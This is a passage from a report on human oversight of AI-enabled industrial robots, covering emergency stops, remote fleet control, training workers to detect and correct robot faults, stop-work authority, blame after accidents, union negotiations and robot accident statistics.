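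A robot's stop function should not pass through the model that controls it. When a worker presses the red button, a separate safety circuit has to cut the power whatever the model outputs. A spoken "stop" is much less dependable, because the model has to recognize the word, interpret it correctly and produce the right response. Voice commands are useful for changing a task, but employers should not count them as emergency stops.

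Safety functions can also miss harmful actions by these robots, because they typically check speed, force, position and distance without regard to what the robot is doing. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is harmless over a mug and harmful over someone's hand. Both movements could be slow and gentle enough to stay within every limit. The paper proposes clearer rules for the AI models as one of several lines of defence. A worker who knows that the mug has moved could also prevent the harm, provided the robot gives some warning.

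A robot can show its next target before it moves, for example with a light on the part it is about to grip. A one-second pause would then give the worker a chance to object. A robot that makes 1,000 moves in a shift would lose nearly 17 minutes this way, so a site might use the pause only for moves near people or with hazardous materials. The display must take its information from the commands that will drive the motors, because a separate language model might describe the plan wrongly.

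Restarting also needs care. A fixed program usually continues from a known step, but a learned model may reassess the scene and select a different action from the one the worker interrupted. Before pressing "start", the worker should give the corrected instruction, check that the robot has accepted it and stand clear, because the first movement may be unexpected.

### Commands from a remote fleet system

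When a worker presses the emergency stop button on a mobile robot, the fleet management software may register only that the robot has stopped responding. It can then send other vehicles around it, perhaps into the next aisle, where people are hurrying to help. To make an area safe, workers need a control that stops every vehicle in the zone, as well as any fixed arms or conveyors there that could still move.

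A stop command sent over a network takes longer to arrive, and it may not arrive at all. If the delay is half a second, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 75 centimetres. Designers can make a wirelessly controlled robot stop when it no longer receives a regular signal, so that a broken connection doesn't leave it running with nobody in control. This causes some needless stops where radio coverage is poor, and the employer should improve the coverage instead of letting the robot run longer without a signal. The vehicle's own sensors and stop button must work without the network.

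Restarting a robot vehicle remotely is riskier than stopping it remotely, because a supervisor in a control room may see an empty aisle on camera and miss the technician kneeling behind the vehicle. If someone on the floor has stopped the vehicle, a sensible rule is that only a person on the floor may reset it, after checking all the way around it. ISO 10218-2 includes a clause on instructions for remote interventions in robot installations.

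Local control should also last until the worker gives it back. Suppose a technician switches a vehicle to local control to remove a broken pallet, but the fleet manager still lists the vehicle as available and assigns it an order. The vehicle cannot follow the order yet, but if the order stays in the queue, the vehicle could drive off as soon as the technician returns it to automatic mode, while the technician is still beside it. Switching to local control should therefore also take the vehicle out of service in the fleet manager, and returning it to service should require a new order and a separate start.

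## Training workers to judge and correct robots

A stop button, enabling device or reset button is useful only to a worker who knows which one to use and what the robot will do afterwards. An induction that covers only where to stand and how to start the machine teaches little of this. The operator of the palletising cell needs at least five kinds of knowledge.

| What the operator must know | A question that tests it |
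|---|---|
| The robot's limits | Which loads does the arm stack badly, and what does the camera not check? |
| The signs of failure | How does a stack look just before it becomes unstable? |
| What each control does | After you open the gate, does the arm still have power, and what would start it again? |
| How to do the task by hand | Could you finish this pallet yourself, with the heavy boxes at the bottom? |
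| When not to intervene | The gripper has dropped a box and is trying again. Should you stop it? |

Workers can learn about a robot's limits and controls from a manual, but they need practice to recognise an unstable stack or finish a pallet by hand. Safety training rightly teaches people to stop the machine if in doubt, so employers can easily forget to teach them when not to intervene.

### What a short induction leaves out

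Figures on what employers teach are scarce. Legler and Bullinger (2025), in *How to achieve human-centered automation*, remark that workplace training often explains exceptional situations only in speech or writing and lets people practise only normal work, but they did not survey employers. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, found that refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, but that the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

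Legler and Bullinger's own experiment suggests how people behave after training of this kind. Forty-eight people, most of them probably students, attached eight strips of tape to a car part held by a heavy industrial robot. They first set the part's height by moving a palm up or down in front of the robot. The researchers told everyone to stop and return to a safety zone if they noticed anything abnormal. Everyone then practised at least ten normal cycles, but nobody practised dealing with a fault.

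In some later cycles, a hidden experimenter made the arm jerk in the wrong direction for about ten seconds. Half of the participants had no warning display. They started attaching tape while the arm was still moving during 47 percent of the faults in the first cycle of a round and 42 percent in the third. The other half had lights on the robot that turned orange and a screen that explained the fault. They did so during 5 percent of the faults in the first cycle and 3 percent in the third.

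The participants without a display had all heard the rule about abnormal events, but many did not apply it. Some may have noticed the jerking and correctly judged it harmless. The participants also believed they would earn more by working faster. The large effect of the lights suggests that an employer should check a robot's warnings before blaming the workers' training. However, the researchers had staged the faults, so the display never had to detect one, as a real robot's software would.

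Experienced operators can miss things too. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* reports that five of 15 operators in a working cobot unit had trouble noticing key elements of the situation during a test of situation awareness. All of them correctly answered more than half of the questions about what the situation meant. These operators may therefore need practice in knowing where to look more than another explanation of how the cobot works.

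### When to step in and when to wait

Experience with a robot seems to affect when people intervene. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 people from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The researchers classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced, based on their self-reported background.

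Participants watched a map, camera images and status messages. In each tunnel they could help the robot once, by marking a point on the map for it to drive to. The simulation then ended, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. Everyone saw the same recorded drive until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the participants.

Each tunnel included a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference point, ten seconds after the robot got stuck. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. The other two groups acted closer to the reference point. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because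 it sometimes recovered by itself.

The robot covered significantly more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' help made no significant difference overall, and some of it reduced the area covered. Both when and where people sent the robot mattered. Experienced participants guided it away from the place where it had failed, but in one tunnel novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

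In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It drove without serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants caught this. A robot that drives smoothly to the wrong place shows no obvious sign of failure, so the supervisor has to know both the task and the robot. The worker who knows where solvent belongs has this kind of task knowledge.

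Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. So a trainer who asks new operators whether they feel ready could get a misleading answer.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice the problem themselves. This preference seemed strongest among novices, though the difference between groups was not significant. The robot might well have asked for help in the narrow passage, but probably not while driving smoothly into a tunnel it had already explored.

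With only five people in the experienced group, one unusually patient person could change its average considerably. The analysis also appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four and a patient person is likely to be patient in every tunnel. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Some of the experienced participants had used this simulator for years, so they may have done better because they knew the screen. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone to become an expert, so it cannot show that a course would make novices perform like the experienced group. The limit of one intervention may also have favoured patience, since stepping in early used up the only chance to help.

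In the simulated tunnels, waiting only caused delay. A novice who stops an arm because it is moving strangely beside a colleague is doing the right thing, even if an expert would have expected it to recover. Training can teach workers to stop a robot at once if someone could get hurt, and otherwise to give it a set time to recover. The site's records can help set that time. If nine out of ten stalled vehicles free themselves within 15 seconds, a worker who steps in after five seconds will usually be wasting effort.

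### Meeting failures during training

A trainer can warn people that a system will sometimes fail, or let them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared these approaches using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A software aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers analysed the results of 23 engineering students.

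All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. It worked perfectly throughout training for one group, but for the other it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. Students kept a record of every fault, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also checked the system more often between alarms, making about 19 requests for information per minute, while the first group made 14.

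The difference had almost disappeared by the next missed alarm, which 22 percent of the warned group and 18 percent of the trained group failed to notice. The warned group had probably learned from the first one. The main benefit of the training was therefore that people experienced their first missed alarm in a classroom, which matters a great deal if the first one at work could injure someone.

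The training did not help with wrong advice. For the last fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of students ordered the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. By contrast, students in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise checked diagnoses more carefully after meeting false ones in training, but they did not check the system more when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that has failed. An operator who has practised catching leaning stacks may still accept a wrong destination on the screen, so training needs to include both kinds of error.

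About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had first looked at all the information they needed to reject it. These students needed practice in interpreting the readings, or in trusting their own conclusion over the software's. Telling them to check more would not have helped.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The first conclusion is compatible with Bahner and colleagues' results, because practice with a system that always works is very different from practice with one that fails. The second fits their finding on false diagnoses. An employer can reasonably hope that practice with failures will make workers watch more closely, but should not count on it to make them overrule confident advice. Having workers make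 their own judgment before they see the robot's answer may work better for that.

Whether the gain transfers to robots is also uncertain. Bahner and colleagues' students worked at a screen and were tested on the same day they were trained, so the experiment did not test how they would do a month later. The nearest evidence from a robot cell is discouraging. Legler and Bullinger's participants without a display disregarded almost as many faults in the third cycle as in the first, possibly because ignoring the faults had no bad consequences and nobody explained them during the experiment. On the simulated spacecraft, by contrast, a missed fault eventually pushed the readings out of their safe range. A trainer who stages a harmless fault should therefore make sure everyone finds out what it was and what it could have led to.

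### Skills that fade between failures

Workers can also lose skills they have learned. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. Designers automate most of a job but keep a person to take over when the automation fails. That person gets no practice while the automation does the work. When it fails, they have to handle an unusual problem with little information, which takes more skill than usual, and by then their skill has declined.

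Bainbridge was also concerned that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running those plants by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same could happen in a warehouse. Someone who stacked pallets by hand for ten years before the robot arm arrived knows which boxes crush easily. A colleague who joined afterwards has never learned this and needs full training in the manual task rather than a refresher.

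Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, operators should also practise general strategies for solving problems. She points out that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. An employer might instead be tempted to cut training because the robot hardly ever fails.

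Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft. Later researchers have measured how quickly people forget such procedures. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, spent two hours teaching 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour, in one of three forms. About two weeks after the training, everyone started the plant again without help.

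The table gives the share of possible mistakes that students made at the end of training and at the final test.

| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Steps that depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% → 53% | 25% → 67% | 27% → 64% |
| Written exercises | 22% → 42% | 17% → 60% | 20% → 43% |
| One attempt, as a test | 20% → 39% | 20% → 60% | 27% → 48% |
| Four practice runs with a manual | 20% → 26% | 13% → 35% | 24% → 35% |

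Some of the decline is due to the method, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best run at the end of training with only the first run at the final test. The comparison between refreshers is more reliable. Students who had practised made the fewest mistakes in all three tasks, although not every difference was statistically significant. The three refreshers together did not significantly reduce mistakes on the steps that depended on a reading. The practice group had four attempts and a manual, while the test group had one attempt and no manual, so the extra repetition may explain part of the practice group's advantage.

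Less demanding refreshers can also help. A review of research on high-risk industries by Marina Klostermann and colleagues found that even watching a video can help people recall a skill (described in Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). Less experienced employees gain more from practical exercises than from going over the steps in their heads. Vogel and colleagues tested a virtual-reality refresher with 24 trainee chemical technicians, who made fewer errors and responded faster in simulated emergencies. The trial was small, but the participants were training for the actual job.

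Manual skills fade too. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes two studies in which people who had learned an exercise on a robotic-surgery simulator were slower and less accurate and made more errors after six or 12 weeks without practice. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* estimated that novices kept 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors after a year.

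Judging by these figures, workers may forget a sequence of steps sooner than a hand movement, but the experiments differ too much in their tasks and training for a firm comparison. If the same is true in robot cells, an operator may still be good at stacking boxes a year after training but forget within weeks how to restart the arm safely. A card on the fence listing the restart steps would then be a cheap and useful addition to the training.

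### A drill for the palletising cell

The following drill is an invented example that takes about half an hour. A real site would have to adapt it to its own risk assessment.

1. **Prepare.** The technician loads a program that places one layer of light, empty boxes four centimetres out of line, and sets the camera to accept the stack. Every safety function stays on. The operators know that drills take place, but not when. The trainer stands within reach of the emergency stop, and an agreed word ends the drill if something really goes wrong.
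2. **Plant the fault.** The arm builds the stack. The trainer notes when the crooked layer becomes visible, and keeps the finished pallet from leaving the cell if nobody reacts.
3. **Stop.** The operator presses the normal stop, because nobody is in danger, and says aloud what is wrong. The trainer records how long this took and which button the operator used.
4. **Recover by hand.** The operator locks off the robot, enters the cell, removes the crooked layer and finishes the pallet from a printed pattern. The technician then restores the normal program and camera settings, and a second person checks them. Otherwise the drill could leave behind a camera that accepts leaning stacks.
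5. **Hand over.** A colleague takes over as if the shift had just ended. The operator explains what failed, what is done and what remains. The colleague repeats this back, signs for the cell, checks that nobody is inside the fence and that the order is right, and restarts the arm.
6. **Explain.** The trainer shows everyone the fault, including anyone who missed it, and asks what they saw and why they acted as they did.

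The next drill should use a different error, such as a wrong label, since people seem to learn about one kind of failure at a time. The trainer should occasionally stage something that looks odd but needs no intervention, such as the gripper making its one permitted retry. An operator who stops the arm during the retry has learned to react to anything unusual and still needs to learn what is normal.

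Bahner and colleagues' results support the planted fault in this drill, and Frank and Kluge's support the practice by hand, but both come from students working at screens. The explanation at the end is a reasonable inference from the experiments on whether people learn from a fault. The handover is based on practical judgement. Nobody appears to have tested a complete drill like this in a robot cell, or measured how often workers would need to repeat it. Once a month is a sensible starting point, given how much the students forgot in two weeks, and a site can lengthen the interval if its operators forget more slowly.

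Legler and Bullinger recommend simulating safe failures to keep workers attentive, but Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often failures are simulated. If a robot cell builds 2,000 pallets a month, one simulated failure a month adds only 0.05 percentage points to its failure rate. Workers may still dismiss a real failure as an exercise, so they need to treat every failure as real until the trainer says otherwise.

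A site can learn little about an operator from one drill, since even someone who catches 90 percent of faults will miss one in ten. It can learn more by combining results. If five operators each do a drill every month, the site has 60 results after a year, and a detection rate of 60 percent instead of 90 would mean 24 missed faults instead of six. The results will be reliable only if operators do not expect punishment for a miss, because otherwise they have a reason to find out the date of the next drill.

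## Whether workers are free to question and stop robots

An operator who catches every planted fault in a drill may still let a real one pass during production. The trainer wants the operator to press the stop button, but on a busy afternoon the shift may be 40 pallets behind and five colleagues may depend on the robot arm. The last person who stopped it without good reason may have had to explain this to a manager.

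Suppose the operator sees a leaning stack and estimates a one in five chance that it will fall. Stopping to check costs the company 100 euros in lost output, and a fallen stack costs 2,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 400 euros, so the company gains if the operator stops. But four out of five such stops will be needless, and the log will show who made them. If the stack falls in a lorry the next day, perhaps nobody will trace it back to the cell. An operator who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will therefore not press the stop button.

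Output targets strengthen this incentive if they measure the number of pallets but not their condition on arrival. Respect for the machine can have the same effect, because an operator with a vague suspicion may feel foolish contradicting an expensive robot that has built thousands of good stacks. In the experiment with the healthcare robot, many people followed the robot's time even though they suspected it was wrong and had no manager to answer to.

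### Job control and coupling

A worker can have a stop button and still have very little job control. A packer who can halt a robot in an emergency may have no say in which order comes next, how to pack it or how fast the boxes arrive.

*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) summarises Robert Karasek's 1979 model, which predicts stress from the combination of a job's demands and the worker's control. A demanding job is stressful if the worker has little control, but "active" if the worker has a lot, and Karasek considered active jobs the healthiest kind. A robot that takes over heavy lifting when the worker decides to call it lowers demands without reducing control, while one that delivers a part every 20 seconds, whether or not the worker is ready, raises demands and reduces control.

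The model fits real jobs less well. In a large survey of German workers, Niehaus and colleagues found no consistent effect of automation on wellbeing, even after considering how much autonomy workers felt they had. They also found that much of the automation made decisions and left workers to carry them out. The researchers would prefer systems that help workers gather information and decide.

Technological coupling is how closely the timing of a person's work depends on a machine. Suppose five packers send a total of ten boxes a minute to a palletising cell, and the conveyor has no room for waiting boxes. If the operator stops the robot arm for two minutes, the packers have to stop too. The company loses 20 boxes of output and ten minutes of the packers' combined working time. If the packers earn a bonus for output, the operator's caution also reduces their pay.

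Now suppose the conveyor has room for 30 waiting boxes. The packers, who fill 10 boxes a minute, can keep working for three minutes before it is full, so a two-minute stop doesn't interrupt them as long as the arm can catch up. An arm that stacks 12 boxes a minute clears the 20 waiting boxes in ten minutes while the packers keep working. This makes it much easier for the operator to press the stop button. Storage space costs money, so employers have reason to remove it, and they may not notice that doing so makes every stop more unpopular.

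### What workers report

EU-OSHA's 2022 OSH Pulse survey covered more than 27,000 workers. About 3 percent of them, or roughly 800, used robots in their main job that interact with humans. *Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), a report for the EU agency Eurofound, compared these workers with the other respondents, allowing for differences in age, gender, education, contract, occupation, sector and country.

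| What workers said digital technology did | Extra share among people who used such robots |
|---|---|
| Set the speed or pace of their work | 11 percentage points |
| Increased surveillance of them | 8.7 points |
| Reduced their autonomy | 7 points |
| Increased their workload | 5 points |
| Left them working alone | 5 points |

OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopedia, presents these as results about cobots, but the survey's category was wider and could include a cleaning robot or a delivery vehicle. The survey also asked about the effects of "digital technologies" in general at the person's workplace, so a warehouse worker who reported more surveillance might have been thinking of a handheld scanner.

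These figures also do not show that robots caused the differences. Companies with fast, closely monitored work may be the most likely to buy robots, and the controls for sector and occupation would remove only part of that effect. To find out whether robots were the cause, researchers would have to follow the same workers before and after a robot arrived and compare them with similar workers who did not get one.

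In two warehouses that Eurofound studied, in Italy and France, mobile robots bring shelves to workers who stay at a workstation. The system selects each item they pick, and a camera system shows them where to put it. This leaves them little discretion, and they have to adapt to the robots' movements. Yet they described the pace as steady and did not feel more stressed. The Italian workers thought that people doing the same work without robots would rush to outdo each other. At most five shelves can queue at a workstation, which limits how much work can pile up in front of a slow picker.

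At a highly automated factory in Lithuania, workers reported a faster pace and tight deadlines but also more autonomy, because their job was to spot problems in the production data and correct them. The factory pays bonuses to workers who suggest improvements or report problems, including safety problems, whereas many workplaces only refrain from punishing workers who question the system.

Pharmacy technicians at an Italian hospital had less freedom. When their medicine-dispensing robot had a minor fault, they had to call the supplier's on-site technician, even if they could have fixed it themselves. The supplier may have had good reason for this rule, since a badly repaired dispenser could give patients the wrong drug, but the pharmacy technicians found the delays frustrating and felt disempowered.

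Riso and Adascalitei conclude that management choices and the organisation of work cause the harm, rather than the robots themselves. The contrast between the factory and the hospital supports this, as does the French warehouse, where workers can rotate between the robot station and other tasks. However, companies that let researchers in may treat their staff better than most. The warehouses also collected detailed productivity data. The companies Eurofound visited denied using such data to measure individuals, although the technology would have allowed it. A worker who doubts these assurances has a reason to avoid stopping the robot often, because the data could show who stopped it.

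### Experiments on pace and control

An experiment can show cause and effect more clearly because the researchers decide who controls the pace. Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, had 20 people in the Netherlands work with a two-armed cobot to fill boards with coloured tiles. Each person placed one row and the robot placed the other, with matching colours. Before placing a tile, the person had to solve a small counting puzzle on its back. Everyone had 90 seconds per board and did ten boards in each of three arrangements.

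In one arrangement, the person chose the order and the robot followed, and these roles were reversed in the other two. The fast robot worked one tile ahead, so the person never had to wait. The slow robot waited for the person to finish before it placed its next tile. The arm moved at the same speed throughout.

People rated the work as less demanding on all five workload scales when they led than when they followed the fast robot. They also worked faster when they led, taking 6.8 seconds per tile instead of 7.5. With the slow robot, they took 8.5 seconds per tile but felt less mental strain and time pressure than with the fast one.

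The evidence for some of these effects is weak. With five scales, a cautious analyst would require a p-value below 0.01 for each, and only the effects of leading on mental demand (below 0.001) and time pressure (0.007) meet that standard. People also rated the task as physically easier when they led, although the physical work was the same, which suggests that a general liking for the arrangement influenced every rating. When people led, marks on the board also showed them which colour to place, so they did not need to watch the robot to find out. That may have made the task slightly easier regardless of who was in charge.

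Billing, Fraboni and colleagues (2025), in *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, suggest that a lower workload also makes accidents less likely because people make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but van Dijk and colleagues did not measure accidents or whether people would stop a robot that had gone wrong.

*Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, by Wolffgramm and colleagues, comes closer to that question with a study in a small keyboard factory set up in a laboratory. All the operators, including those who had trouble with the situation-awareness test, were students with little or no recent experience of cobots. Forty of them each assembled five keyboards by hand and then five with a cobot, which could fetch and scan a keyboard, collect its 40 keys and inspect the result. Each keyboard had to be finished without errors within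 seven and a half minutes.

One group of participants could only pause the cobot. A second group could also change its speed and take tasks away from it, and a third could change its program as well. The researchers had secretly programmed the cobot to deliver three wrong keys, and counted how many people left them in their holders.

| What the person could change | People | Avoided the wrong keys in most checks | Keyboards finished faster than by hand |
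|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 15 | 6 of 15 | 16 of 75 |
| Pause, speed and tasks | 13 | 4 of 11 | 28 of 64 |
| Pause, speed, tasks and program | 12 | 8 of 11 | 21 of 59 |

Of the 15 people whose only control over the cobot was a pause button, only three used it, once or twice each. The count excludes pauses in direct response to the wrong keys, so it mostly shows that people rarely paused to check their work or catch up. Ten of the 15 complained that the button was too limited, and wanted to change the speed or the division of tasks.

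Participants who had more control mainly used it to go faster. Of the 25 who could change the cobot's speed, 21 raised it, and many then struggled to keep up and missed its errors. Everyone got the same 15-euro gift card, so they had no financial reason to hurry, but the time limit seems to have been enough to make them do so. Half of the people who could change the program said they left it alone because they were short of time. If an employer gives workers control over the pace but keeps a tight target, they may use that control to put themselves under more pressure.

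The group that could reprogram the cobot did best with the wrong keys, perhaps because studying the program kept them alert. Some of them had also deleted the faulty command, so the wrong keys stopped coming. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference. Two people who changed the program without help caused the cobot to miss keys or halt in unexpected places. Most beginners could manage speed and task changes by themselves, but needed an expert nearby to change the program safely.

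### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority is a company rule that lets workers halt a task they think is unsafe, without asking permission or being punished. It can cover situations that the legal right to leave dangerous work does not, such as when a worker has doubts about a robot's load but nobody is in immediate danger. OSHwiki advises that everyone who shares a space with a cobot should be able to stop it with a single action. Stop-work authority gives workers permission to do so.

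A workable rule also has to cover what happens after a worker stops a robot. The worker tells the shift lead what they saw, and someone who understands the robot investigates while it stays stopped. That person either fixes the problem or explains why there was none. If the worker still disagrees, a safety officer or senior technician decides. A shift lead whose bonus depends on output should not make the final decision on restarting after a safety stop, because the bonus gives them a reason to play down the danger. The worker also needs to hear the result, because people who never learn whether they were right will eventually stop raising doubts.

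The production target has to leave time for stops. If a robot cell can build one pallet a minute and the target for an eight-hour shift is 480 pallets, any stop makes the shift miss the target. A target of 465 leaves 15 minutes for checks and lowers planned output by about 3 percent.

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines have long been able to raise a doubt without immediately stopping production. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. A robot cell could have a similar "please check" button that holds the finished pallet but lets the arm start the next one. This would suit a problem like a leaning stack, but not an arm moving towards a person, which needs to stop immediately.

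It is hard to judge from the available evidence how well stop-work authority works around robots. The students rarely used the pause button, which suggests that permission alone changes little, but they faced no danger and had no colleagues. Mines with driverless haul trucks can give people who enter the trucks' area a portable transmitter that stops the trucks around them. Because it can stop a whole group of trucks at once, a false alarm is expensive. Mine operators could learn whether people feel free to use the transmitter by comparing the number of stops with the number of near misses that workers report anonymously.

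### The employer's case for limits

Employers have legitimate reasons to worry about needless stops. Each stop reduces output, and each restart risks someone being in the robot's path when it moves. A stop can also create a hazard. If a robot halts halfway through pouring molten metal, the metal may set in the ladle. A vehicle that stops in a doorway may block an escape route, and if a lifting robot stops with a patient in the air, the nurse has to get the patient down.

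These examples are reasons to teach workers where a stop is dangerous and what to do instead, and to build a safe stopping point into the process. They are weak reasons to discourage stops in general, since most needless stops waste only a few minutes.

Employers have a stronger case for limiting who may override a robot, because two people with that right, like the dispatcher and the forklift driver, can undo each other's corrections. But an employer who lets only one person override the robot can use that as an excuse to ignore what other workers see.

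### The moral crumple zone

Workers may also hold back because they expect to be blamed whatever they do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one form of this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, despite having limited control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company that designed it.

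In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The board criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

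The case fits Elish's description only in part. The operator had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so they had more than minimal control. But Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring task that people are known to do badly, and only that person received a criminal penalty. The moral crumple zone helps explain why the blame was so uneven, though it does not settle how much of it the operator deserved.

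The keyboard experiment shows a milder version of the same thing. The researchers had programmed the cobot to deliver wrong keys, but the participant was responsible for handing in a faultless keyboard and had to repair a defective one. Nine of the 15 people who could only pause the cobot failed most of the checks. In a real factory, a manager might well have blamed carelessness. A fairer reviewer would ask whether the operators could see the error, had time to react and had a control that would help, and who had set the seven-and-a-half-minute limit.

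How an employer assigns blame after one accident affects whether workers step in to prevent the next one. If workers get into trouble both for needless stops and for missed errors, their safest course is to avoid being responsible for the robot. An employer can still discipline someone who deliberately disables a laser scanner, but a worker who stops a robot in good faith has done what the employer asked, even if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

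### What unions have negotiated

When a stoppage in one part of production quickly disrupts the rest, individual workers are reluctant to stop a line, but workers acting together gain bargaining power. Hyundai Motor, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to deploy Atlas humanoids at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. In June 2026, Hyundai workers in South Korea voted 92 percent in favour of authorising a strike and demanded a veto over robots, according to *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026). *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported that the union intended to use the threat of a strike to win job protections.

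The strikes that followed disrupted production for about 120 hours across two shifts and reduced output by an estimated 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The dispute was also about pay, bonuses and the retirement age, so the lost output does not show how much workers would have given up over robots alone.

The reported wage deal between Hyundai Motor and its union did not give the union a veto. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) describes new technology as one of the main obstacles in the talks. Hyundai agreed to share its progress on new technologies openly with the union and to respond to industry changes together with its workers. It will also hire 500 technical workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. The company dropped all ten of its claims for damages and asset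 seizures against the union, according to the Korean-language news report *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026). On 31 August, 61.55 percent of the 31,166 members who voted approved the deal.

Even a veto would have settled only whether Hyundai could bring in robots. Workers beside an Atlas also need to know whether they may stop it, who restarts it and who is responsible for its mistakes. The reported terms cover none of this. The promise to share information could still help if the union uses it to ask these questions before the first robot arrives in a Korean plant.

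In their 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, European employers and unions called for humans to stay in control of machines and AI at work. A principle this general has little effect until a company and its workers turn it into rules for a particular site. At the workplaces Eurofound studied, top managers decided to introduce robots without actively consulting workers or their representatives. The representatives generally did not object, because they expected the robots to make the work safer and less strenuous. They may have been right, but they missed the easiest time to negotiate who could stop or overrule the robots.

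Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a firmer limit on automation. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. The ban protects jobs by keeping people working with the machines, but those workers still need the time, information and authority to correct the machines. Without these, they could end up in the position Elish describes, blamed for a machine they could not control.

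## Accidents during fault clearing, restart and reprogramming

Robots injured workers in 369 recorded accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, sorted them by what people were doing at the time. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent, and installation or preparation for 11 percent. The other 46 percent happened during operation, but typically in abnormal tasks, such as removing an object without having properly stopped the robot, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. The robot crushed or trapped somebody in just over half of the 369 accidents, and hit somebody in another 36 percent.

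Deaths in the United States follow a similar pattern. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 by searching a national census of fatal work injuries. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance. Seventeen of those descriptions specify the work, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for the cause of a fault.

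Most robot injuries are much less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. In 85 percent of them, the worker missed at most seven days of work. The other 159 claims accounted for 91 percent of the 8.3 million dollar total cost, an average of nearly 48,000 dollars each. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as a back strained while loading parts, which can happen without the robot touching anyone.

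### From the fault to the restart

An ordinary fault in the palletising cell could lead to a serious accident in the following way.

1. The arm stops because a sensor cannot detect the next box. It still has power and is only waiting for a signal, so if someone wipes the sensor, the arm may move.
2. The operator opens the gate and goes in. This triggers a protective stop, but a colleague can cancel it by closing the gate and resetting the cell.
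3. The colleague stays at the control panel, and may not be able to see the operator kneeling behind a stack of boxes.
4. The operator clears the fault. If this takes longer than expected, a second person may go in to help while the colleague is looking elsewhere.
5. Someone checks that everybody has come out. They need to know how many people went in, because a cell can look empty when it isn't.
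6. The colleague resets the cell and then, as a separate action, starts the robot.

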